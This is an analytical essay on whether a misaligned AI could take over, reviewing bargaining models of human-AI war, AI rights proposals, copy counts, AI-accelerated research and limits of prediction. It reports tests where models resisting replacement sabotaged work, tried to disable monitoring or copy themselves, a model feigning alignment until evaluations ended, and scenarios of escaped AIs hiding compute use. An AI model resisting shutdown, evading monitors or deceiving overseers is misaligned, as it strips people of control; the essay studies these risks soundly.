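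Gans adds an unusual reason for an AI not to seek power. In his model, an AI can improve only by building other AIs that specialise in particular tasks. An AI that makes paperclips would have to switch on another AI built to accumulate power, and that AI would keep the resources for itself. A clever paperclip maker would foresee this and not switch it on, for the same reason that people should hesitate to build the paperclip maker. But his result depends heavily on the assumption about how AIs improve, because an AI that could improve itself directly, or build a helper that reliably shared its goal, would not face the problem.

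Grace also notes that much of the case for conflict would apply to corporations. They seek power and pursue goals that differ from the public's, yet people mostly manage to live with them. This is good evidence that misaligned goals needn't lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about AI, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign.

### Why two sides might fight when they could make a deal

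Even if an AI has far-reaching aims that compete with ours, the two sides won't necessarily fight. War destroys things that both want, so there should be some way of dividing them that both would prefer to war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational parties sometimes fail to reach such a division, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's explanation to humans and AI.

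Imagine two sides that each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything at stake. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each side more than 0.4, which leaves a fairly wide range of deals.

The deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. If each puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, each expects 0.48 from war, and a deal remains possible because the two expectations add up to 0.96. If each puts its chance at 65 percent, they add up to 1.04, and no division can satisfy both. The sides could in principle settle the disagreement by comparing what they know. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so neither can simply trust what the other says.

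Goldstein thinks this problem would be unusually bad between humans and AIs. Scores on a multiple-choice test are a poor guide to the odds in a conflict. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and many familiar weapons, such as biological ones, might not harm a computer program. People may also be overconfident, since those who think of AIs as docile tools will assume humans are certain to win. An AI might find it hard to correct them, because if its advantage lay in a flaw it had found in their computer systems, revealing the flaw would let them fix it.

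The other reason a deal can fail is that one side can't trust the other to keep it, even if both know exactly how strong the other is. Suppose that there are two periods, with one unit of resources in each, and that the winner of a war in the first period also controls the second. As before, a war destroys a fifth of everything. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning now but will have an 80 percent chance later. If humans fight now, they expect 0.72 in each period, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period the AI could expect 0.64 from a war, so it would leave them at most 0.36. Peace therefore gives humans at most 1.36 in total, so they do better to attack.

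Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave humans 0.75 in each period. Humans would get 1.5 instead of the 1.44 they could expect from an early war, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of 0.16. But once the AI had grown strong, nothing would make it keep its promise. Knowing that humans may reason this way, the AI might try to strike first.

Goldstein's example of such reasoning is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. He expects AIs to gain power faster than any state has, perhaps in sudden jumps that leave little time to negotiate. Some of the most likely compromises would make matters worse by shifting the balance of power themselves. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who let the AI improve itself.

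He also worries that a small war with an AI would be harder to contain than one between states. States at war often respect limits that both can recognise, such as a river or a rule against bombing cities, partly because each has cities of its own to lose. An AI might have no civilians or territory, and its data centres might stand in human cities, so the two sides could offer each other little in return for restraint.

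Goldstein makes a strong case that the usual ways of avoiding war would work less well between humans and AIs, but it doesn't follow that war would be likely. The United States faced a similar shift in power in the late 1940s, when it expected the Soviet Union to build its own atomic bomb. Von Neumann wanted to attack first, as Fearon's reasoning suggests. The government didn't attack, and the war he expected never came. The argument also applies only to AIs with roughly as much power as humanity. Humans could switch off a much weaker AI without a war, and a much stronger one would have little need to negotiate.

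### Giving AIs something to lose

Goldstein suggests several ways to make war less likely, including better measurement of what AIs can do, limits on how fast they improve, a place for them in democratic institutions, and more trade between humans and AIs. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib develop the idea of trade in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The paper argues that current law pushes humans and AIs towards a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. A company owns its AI and can switch it off or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI knows this and so has a strong reason to resist, which gives the company, and eventually the government, more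 reason to shut it down.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, since it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also doubt the value of a bare right not to be shut down. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable, and whatever the AI gained from the right, humans would lose. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use for its own purposes. Neither side could enforce a single contract not to destroy the other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. But the profits from billions of small deals would give each side a reason not to destroy the other. An AI with property would also have something a court could take away, so the law could begin to deter it.

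In Saklakov's terms, trade would make cooperation more rewarding and shutdown less likely, both of which would make a takeover less attractive. This seems sensible for an AI of moderate power, although owning property could also help the AI gain power. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives would usually outweigh that danger. They also argue that people could have something to sell for a long time, even to AIs that were better at everything, because an AI whose time is valuable enough may gain by hiring humans for less valuable jobs. But they set aside AIs so strong that they "may simply not need anything from humans", which are the ones many people fear most.

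Such an AI might not be hostile. Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), argues that an AI that no longer needs us also has less reason to harm us. People who want only a comfortable life would be cheap to satisfy in a very rich economy, and fighting them would be a nuisance. Mohseni, in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), reports and partly accepts this view. But in Mohseni's own model, much can change when an AI stops needing people.

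### What happens when the AI no longer needs people

Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share x, and an AI, which keeps the rest. A few other quantities decide what happens:

- θ is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it can do nothing without people, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- x̄ is the share that humans must receive to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, the AI's productivity falls to θ.
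- x_h is the share that makes humans exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- γ is the cost that humans can impose on the AI if negotiations fail, as a fraction of the most it could ever produce.

Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is humans' share of resources and s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive for them, s is 4, and they can reach the same welfare with a quarter of the resources, so x_h = 1/s = 0.25. Suppose also that x̄ is 0.3.

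Now take an AI that doesn't care about people at all. If it works alone and keeps everything, it produces θ, measured as a fraction of its maximum. If it gives humans a share x that is large enough to keep their institutions going, it produces 1 − x. It gains from the deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so the largest share it would be willing to give up is just under 1 − θ. That share must be at least x̄, or the AI gets no help, and more than x_h, or humans are no better off than before. Both sides can therefore gain only if

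θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With these numbers, a deal is possible only if θ is below 0.7. At a θ of 0.5, the AI would have 0.5 if it worked alone and 0.7 if it worked with humans and gave them 0.3. At 0.8, it would have 0.8 alone, so working with humans and keeping 0.7 would leave it worse off. The result depends on how much the AI relies on people, not on its overall capability, because making it ten times as capable multiplies both what it produces alone and what it produces with help by ten.

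Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans only enough to keep them working or what they could get without a deal, whichever is more. With x̄ at 0.3, this happens to be enough, since humans need only 0.25. But in Mohseni's illustrations x̄ is only 0.05. If s is still 4, that share gives humans a welfare of about 0.18, less than a third of what they had before AI.

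If θ reaches 1, the AI loses something with every unit it leaves to humans, so there is nothing left to trade. Humans can then rely only on the damage they could do, as states with nuclear weapons do. The AI gets 1 − γ without a deal and 1 − x with one, so it prefers the deal only if x is less than γ. Since humans need x to be more than 0.25, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of everything the AI could produce. The table shows how this requirement grows with the AI's independence.

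| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give up for human help (1 − θ) | Cost humans must be able to impose (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | More than 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | More than 0.25 |

A fixed threat also weakens as the AI grows. If humans can destroy 30 units of output and the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.3 and humans are safe. If the AI's output rises to 1,000 while the threat stays the same, γ falls to 0.03.

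The remaining hope is that the AI cares about people. Mohseni calculates how much weight a fully independent AI would have to give human welfare, compared with its own goal, to leave humans as well off as before. In this example, the weight must be at least 28 percent if the AI's capability is 1 and at least 97.5 percent if its capability is 100. The exact figures mean little because they depend on how one measures human welfare and progress toward the AI's goal, but the reason they rise is more important. A more capable AI could do more for its own goal with the land and energy that people use, so it has to care more about people to leave them alone.

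This last result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, the assumption that the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing relative to ours. If the AI wanted a limited amount of something, it would need much less goodwill to treat us well. Mohseni also assumes, without proof, that more capable AIs will be more independent of people, have more bargaining power, and be able to do people more harm at less risk to themselves. The assumption about independence is plausible in the long run, since robots might eventually build and run everything an AI needs, but it is much less certain over ten or twenty years. Most of the model also treats all humans as one party and all AIs as another, which favours whichever side is in fact more divided.

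An AI that gains nothing from us might still do us no harm. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that humans keep what they have if the AI can get everything it wants without touching it. But they could lose a good deal without a war, for example if AIs simply outbid them for land and energy. Mohseni mentions the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Nobody had anything against the horses, but they had stopped earning their keep. (Unlike horses, people own property, vote and can see what is coming.)

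Mohseni's model and Salib and Goldstein's proposal are more compatible than they seem. Trade can keep the peace while AIs need people, which may be for much or all of the twenty years, but it can't do so permanently if that need disappears. The weeks or years just before it does may be the most dangerous, because humans will then have the strongest reason to halt the AI's development and the AI will have the strongest reason to avoid being halted.

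### What existing models' behaviour shows

All of this is theory about AIs that don't exist yet, but some existing models have acted in tests as if they wanted power. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models learned that a system with different goals was about to replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable the software that monitored them, or tried to copy themselves to another server. They were acting on goals they had picked up from the test's own instructions. The experiments therefore show that a model can work out that survival is useful for a goal, which is the first step of instrumental convergence, but not that it has lasting goals of its own.

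Games offer some evidence too. Salib and Goldstein mention a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which several models sought power. They also describe CICERO, an AI that persuaded human players of the strategy game *Diplomacy* to form alliances with it and then broke those alliances. But players win *Diplomacy* by gaining territory at one another's expense, so an AI that had learned to play it well might behave this way whatever it wanted outside the game, or even if it wanted nothing.

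This is worrying evidence about honesty. The model had a preference that its makers hadn't intended, acted on it and didn't tell them. But it used its freedom to do less work, not to gain money, access or influence, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause. Mohseni offers another reason not to infer an AI's aims from concealment alone. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to hide its ability even if its aims matched theirs.

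Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately produced a version of Claude with a goal that people wouldn't want, to see whether it would hide the goal. In testing, the model decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. So a model with such a goal might well try to conceal it, but because the researchers put the goal there themselves, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Concealment also doesn't by itself reveal an AI's aims. Mohseni argues that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI that wanted to continue would have a reason to hide its ability even if its aims matched theirs.

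A model with a drive for power would instead gather money, access or influence across unrelated tasks, keep them after each task ended, and accept worse results now for more control later, all without instructions that suggested such a goal. None of these experiments found behaviour like that. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the experiments used models much weaker than today's, and a model that wanted power would have good reason to hide it during a test.

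## How quickly could one such AI become many, or become smarter?

An AI that wanted power would be a fairly minor threat if it remained a single mind at von Neumann's level, because it would need governments to act on its ideas, as he did. But anyone who has an AI's files can run it on a second machine, or on a million, and an AI that is good at AI research could help build a smarter successor.

### Winning by numbers

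Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that each AI can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and that the AIs cooperate to overthrow us. He argues that their lack of bodies wouldn't make us safe. To illustrate this, he imagines another planet with a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as numerous as we are, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet.

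One AI could become many because training it takes far more computation than running a copy. During training, the developer runs the unfinished model on huge amounts of text and practice problems, repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer does this only once. Every copy then uses the same finished parameters and needs only enough computation for its own work.

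Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He assumed that a human-level AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used to train the AI could instead run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

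### The same sum with present-day figures

The division is sound, but 10^30 operations is far more than any known training run has used. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and about six for each token it learns from. Leading developers keep the size of their models secret, so for a rough update, suppose that a model uses a trillion parameters at a time, that it learned from 30 trillion tokens, and that each working copy produces 50 tokens a second.

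- Running one copy takes 2 × 10^12 × 50 = 10^14 operations a second.
- Training takes 6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^26 operations.
- The training computation could therefore run one copy for 1.8 × 10^12 seconds, or about 57,000 years.

Running a copy takes as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, but training takes over 5,000 times less, so the computation used for training could run only 57,000 copies for a year. Developers also train models by rewarding them for solving problems, which could make the training total several times larger, though probably not thousands of times larger.

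However, a large developer has many more chips than one such training run needs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it reaches a fifth of that speed in practice, it can run two copies. Companies publish little about their hardware, so the table below uses round numbers and assumes that a large developer has the equivalent of one million H100s and the whole world has 30 million. It also covers models that need a tenth as much computing power to run, or ten times as much.

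| Operations per second for each copy | Copies on 1 million chips | Copies on 30 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 20 million | 600 million |
| 10^14 | 2 million | 60 million |
| 10^15 | 200,000 | 6 million |

The price of AI work provides a separate check on the table's estimate of the number of copies. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on AI research problems. An attempt cost $282 on average for the best model and $9,123 for an expert. Nearly all of the expert's cost was presumably salary, at $119 an hour, which implies about 75 hours of work. At that rate, AI can do a 2,000-hour working year of similar research for about $7,500. Renting a million H100s at the study's price of $2.50 an hour would cost about $22 billion a year. The same sum would buy 2.9 million working years of AI research, which is close to the table's middle estimate of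 2 million copies.

Current models fall short of von Neumann in some ways, and one that matched him might need much more computation for each thought, so neither calculation shows that 2 million von Neumanns could be at work today. But if such a model needed about as much computation as current ones, its developer could run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies within days of finishing it, just by reassigning chips from other work.

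### Between one genius and a million civilisations

Grace thinks that AIs collectively slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas AIs as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Both judgements are easy to accept, but nearly everything that might happen falls between the two cases. A million civilisations, each with about 5 billion people of working age, would have 5 × 10^15 workers. The numbers in the table range from 200,000 times von Neumann to only about an eighth of one civilisation.

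The AIs could do more scientific work than their number suggests. Two million copies that never stopped would work as many hours as almost 9 million people with full-time jobs. The world has perhaps ten million full-time researchers, and hardly any of them are as capable as von Neumann was. One developer's AIs could therefore do about as much scientific thinking as all of humanity does, and do it better, but they would not add a comparable number of nurses, soldiers or electricians.

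Grace leaves open how much of that work would serve the AIs' own aims. In one future she considers possible, AIs spend most of their thinking on tasks people assign, and the part they spend on scheming is at first too small to win much power quickly. They come to do most of the world's thinking only over several decades, and by then people have long experience of dealing with their attempts to gain power.

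The share of their time that AIs could divert to a takeover matters as much as their number. If 2 million copies secretly spent 1 percent of their time on it, that would equal 20,000 copies working full-time, about as many as a large company's research staff. At a hundredth of a percent, it would equal 200. The copies could all stop working for their owners at once, but then the owners would notice and could cut the power. It would therefore be hard for the AIs to keep a large conspiracy secret while they depended on someone else's machines.

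Karnofsky expects AIs to escape this difficulty by getting what he calls a headquarters, property where they can run servers without anyone shutting them down. They might recruit people to rent it for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work while they do something else. At two copies per chip and $2.50 an hour for each chip, running 20,000 copies would cost about $220 million a year. A big company could easily afford that, but an AI without a bank account would have to earn or steal the money and then spend it without attracting attention.

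He thinks a world in which people cautiously run very few human-level AIs could also be dangerous, because a single escaped AI would find plenty of spare computers to fill with copies of itself and few other AIs competing for them. This is a good reason to guard the computers as well as the AIs. But the argument assumes that the escaped AI could hack its way onto enough machines, or pay for them, before anyone traced it.

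### What copies gain and what holds them back

A group of copies would have some advantages over a group of people of the same size. No copy would need years of schooling. If one worked out how a complicated factory operated, it could write down everything it had learned, and the others could read it in seconds. A developer could also train the next version on what thousands of copies had learned in different jobs, so that every new copy started with all of it. Like Bostrom's copy clan, the copies would not waste effort on conflicting aims.

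But the blind spots that copies share would make it harder for them to catch mistakes. If a thousand people each misjudge 10 percent of plans for unrelated reasons, the majority will almost never be wrong, but if a thousand copies all misjudge the same 10 percent, taking a vote doesn't help. For example, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human researchers measured how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A million copies with that habit would produce many false discoveries, although people could fix the habit in every copy by correcting it once.

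The copies' shared weaknesses would also help their opponents. A test that exposed one copy's real aims might expose every copy's, and a trick that stopped one could stop the rest. Human conspirators have different weaknesses, so catching one doesn't necessarily show how to catch the others.

Extra copies would also help research less than one might expect from their number, because researchers must test their ideas. In AI research, these tests need the same chips that the copies run on, so a developer that used every chip to run AI researchers would have none left for experiments.

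### How much AI already speeds up AI research

If AIs can use spare computing power to make better AIs, that may be more dangerous than using it to run more copies. The best evidence on how far this has gone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they used to. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI alone would be speeding up progress about 1.7 times, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

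Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the pace of improvement increased by an estimated factor of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

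Outsiders can't fully check any of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration. METR has a reputation to protect and took no payment from Anthropic, which are good reasons to trust its judgement, but that judgement covers only one company over one year.

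Doubling the pace of AI progress probably takes much more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because developers use more computation to train them and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four without faster growth in training computation, better algorithms must contribute three units a year, three times as much as before.

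Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers must do nine times as much work to triple the speed. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally put their gain at about twelve times. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is better than giving each one nine colleagues, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

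Other evidence suggests smaller gains. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), technical staff thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these figures were too high. Anthropic has said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that each researcher therefore gets more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The higher estimates are for a later date, when Anthropic had better models, which may explain part of the difference.

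The same formula allows another explanation for the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for testing them. If Anthropic did so, AI would be responsible for less than half of the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* computation was not the cause, but more computation for experiments could have been. The objection seems plausible, and it matters for a takeover because AIs can't order new chips for themselves, so the people who pay for chips can slow the research down as long as faster research needs more of them.

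METR's finding is also about the speed of progress, not whether the AIs are dangerous yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low.

### Better experiments, but few new ideas

To make its successors much cleverer, an AI would need to be able to write code and to have good judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to measure this judgement separately. The model being tested proposed experiments on eight new problems, such as choosing the best data for training a language model. A second AI, which was the same in every case, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least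 two for each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard.

The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, could match the human standard with 2.3 times less computation. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is quite uncertain. The trend is clearer. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

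Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good solution, but the quality of their final results is improving at the same pace as before. Given the full 40 hours, models have been doubling their score relative to the experts about every 14.6 months since 2023. This difference could matter for a takeover, because an AI that reaches human-level answers more quickly is similar to having more copies of it, while one that finds better answers than people can is on its way to superintelligence.

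The models' solutions also contained few new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of them, and it found none with an important component that was new to the literature. It found none among the human experts' solutions either, so the result doesn't show a clear human advantage. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power for anyone to invent something. But the models did well on a test that rewards skilful use of known methods, and such methods might eventually run out.

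The problems were also tidier than most research because there was a quick, accurate way to score progress on every attempt, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could have been chance.

Judging which projects are worth starting may be harder still. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for research on AI safety, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent and another human researcher would be expected to score about 77. (The test can't show who was right when they disagreed, since nobody carried out the projects.)

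Together, *TasteVal* and *TASTE* suggest that AI is already very good at improving known methods when success is easy to measure, but weaker at judging which projects deserve the effort. Anthropic's faster progress shows that improving known methods is enough to speed up research considerably. It may not be enough to take AI far beyond human ability, unless many small improvements together achieve what no single idea could.

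### Why a feedback loop need not be fast

Even if better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress won't necessarily explode. Grace points out that technology has long helped people improve technology, and that feedback loops can run at very different speeds. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months and the third less than seven. But if each takes 2.5 times as much work, the second will take 15 months and the third almost 19.

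| Work needed, compared with the previous generation | Months for each of five generations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 | About 3 years |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 2.5 times | 12, 15, 19, 23, 29 | About 8 years |

All three cases look the same at the start, so we can't tell which one we are in just from evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research once. Davidson (2026) similarly writes in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings convinced him AI will take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but made him only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more computing power. The findings are evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large speed-up, since one has already happened. But the shortage could still become serious later, when AI has multiplied the researchers'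 labour many times more. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them until they had bigger computers.

An AI that wants power for itself faces another difficulty if it works in a developer's laboratory, because the next model it helps build might not share its aims. To benefit, it would have to influence the new model's aims without anyone noticing, or have aims that the new model would serve anyway. It could avoid this problem by making copies of itself, but that wouldn't make it any smarter.

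Even in the slowest case in the table, five generations would take about eight of the twenty years, and the fifth would do research 32 times as fast as people and AI do today. The main difference from the faster cases is that people would have years, instead of months, to examine each generation before using it to build the next.

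## Can greater intelligence overcome fewer resources and an unpredictable world?

However quickly AI improves, a misaligned AI would probably start with far fewer resources than the people and states it opposed, and would have to act in a world that nobody can fully predict. Whether intelligence could make up for these disadvantages depends partly on headroom, which is how far performance at a task can rise above the best human level.

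Some tasks have no headroom. Any careful adult can draw every game of tic-tac-toe, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat them. Chess has plenty. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the program Stockfish an Elo rating of 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. But a task can also have little headroom because it is too hard, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Nobody can tell whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next month, and a much cleverer forecaster could hardly do better.

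### Why skill may matter less for distant goals

The weather is hard to predict because it is chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) gives the example of a pinball machine, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty is about 244 million (5^12) times larger, so an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more bounces, because four bounces multiply the error by 625.

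In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply this idea to the struggle for power. They accept for the sake of argument that an AI could be far better than people in many fields and have long-term goals. But they distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until someone tries them. Plans to raise a company's value over ten years or to take over the world are strategies of this kind.

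They argue that the value of skill depends on how far ahead someone has to predict. Simple rules are good enough for very easy predictions. Further ahead, prediction gets harder and skill makes more difference. But eventually a chaotic system becomes so unpredictable that the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. With weather, this happens after about ten days, when simulations become less accurate than the historical average for that place. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, similarly advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, where effort helps most.

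Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are chaotic in roughly this sense, because their future depends on many people who are hard to predict. They conclude that an AI engineer could be much better than a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any. They doubt that elaborate schemes with many branching moves and countermoves, which they call "three-dimensional chess", would work well outside games.

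They also expect long-range strategy to be hard for an AI to learn. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step carries a 10 percent chance of a dead end. It will finish a 10-step task about a third of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will almost never find out what works. A chess program can avoid this problem by playing millions of games and returning to any position, but nobody can replay a decade of politics. Developers have since used rewards to train AIs on long problems in mathematics and coding, so the obstacle was less serious there than it seemed in 2022, but a computer can check the answers to those problems.

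Barak and Edelman rely partly on Swedish test scores, which are a poor guide to minds far beyond the human range. The line they draw between occupations with short-term and long-term goals is also blurry. A reader of their blog pointed out that some research takes decades. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Meanwhile, many companies plan only for the next quarter, and many politicians only for the next election.

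### Why a contest doesn't require perfect foresight

An AI in a struggle with people would only need to make better decisions than they did, even if it couldn't predict the future well. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if unpredictability made long-term plans useless, people couldn't carry them out either, yet they build railways and win wars. Anyone who claims that chaos would cancel out an AI's greater intelligence would have to show that humans have already found almost all the useful patterns in the world, and continuing scientific progress suggests that they haven't.

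People can also avoid or control what they can't predict. A couple who book a hall for their wedding don't need to know whether it will rain. In a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argued that an AI could also look for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. These abilities have limits, but there may be much more room to improve them than to improve prediction.

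Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Barak and Edelman that they had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems eventually settle into the same overall pattern of behaviour however they start, but wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time without settling down. Barak answered that the predictable part of such growth is fairly simple, so a simple model will capture it about as well as a complicated one.

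Both could be right. Anyone can predict that money and computers will be useful in ten years, so an AI doesn't need to be unusually good at long-range forecasting to know that it should gather them. It could do so through a series of short tasks at which it excelled. Another reader suggested that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning would make simple short-term plans instead, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. This seems the best answer to Barak and Edelman, because most of what they say about prediction could be true and a takeover still wouldn't need an intricate plan.

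A small advantage in each decision can also add up. Suppose that a struggle consists of many separate rounds and the cleverer side has a 55 percent chance of winning each one. It will win most of 101 rounds about 84 percent of the time, and most of 1,001 rounds about 99.9 percent of the time. Faster correction of mistakes would help too. If the errors in a plan double every week, someone who reviews it every four weeks lets them grow sixteenfold between reviews, while someone who reviews it weekly lets them only double. (An AI could review its plans every minute, but this would be pointless if it had to wait months for an election result or the first output of a new factory.)

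So an AI's advantage probably shrinks the further ahead it commits to a single plan, but grows with the number of decisions it can make and revise. The AI must survive long enough to benefit from those decisions. If each of the 101 rounds also carried a 1 percent chance that people would discover the AI and shut it down for good, it would have a 36 percent chance of lasting to the end.

The chess program Stockfish shows that a player can dominate without faultless judgement. In some blocked positions, one side has extra pieces that can't get through, and a beginner can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish rates that side as winning. It still beats every human, because such positions are rare and it is better at nearly everything else.

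### Chess with missing pieces

Chess is one of the few contests in which people have measured how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. A strong player facing a weak one often plays at "odds", starting without one or more pieces. A queen is usually valued at 9 points, a rook at 5, a bishop or knight at 3 and a pawn at 1, so a full side is worth 39 points, not counting the king.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the anonymous blogger titotal reports playing Stockfish with several handicaps imposed on it. By titotal's estimate, an amateur rated about 1100 would have less than one chance in a million of winning a normal game against it. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost one game in ten by avoiding serious mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, or 30 percent more. Exchanging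 all the bishops and knights would make that 27 to 18, or 50 percent more, and leave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

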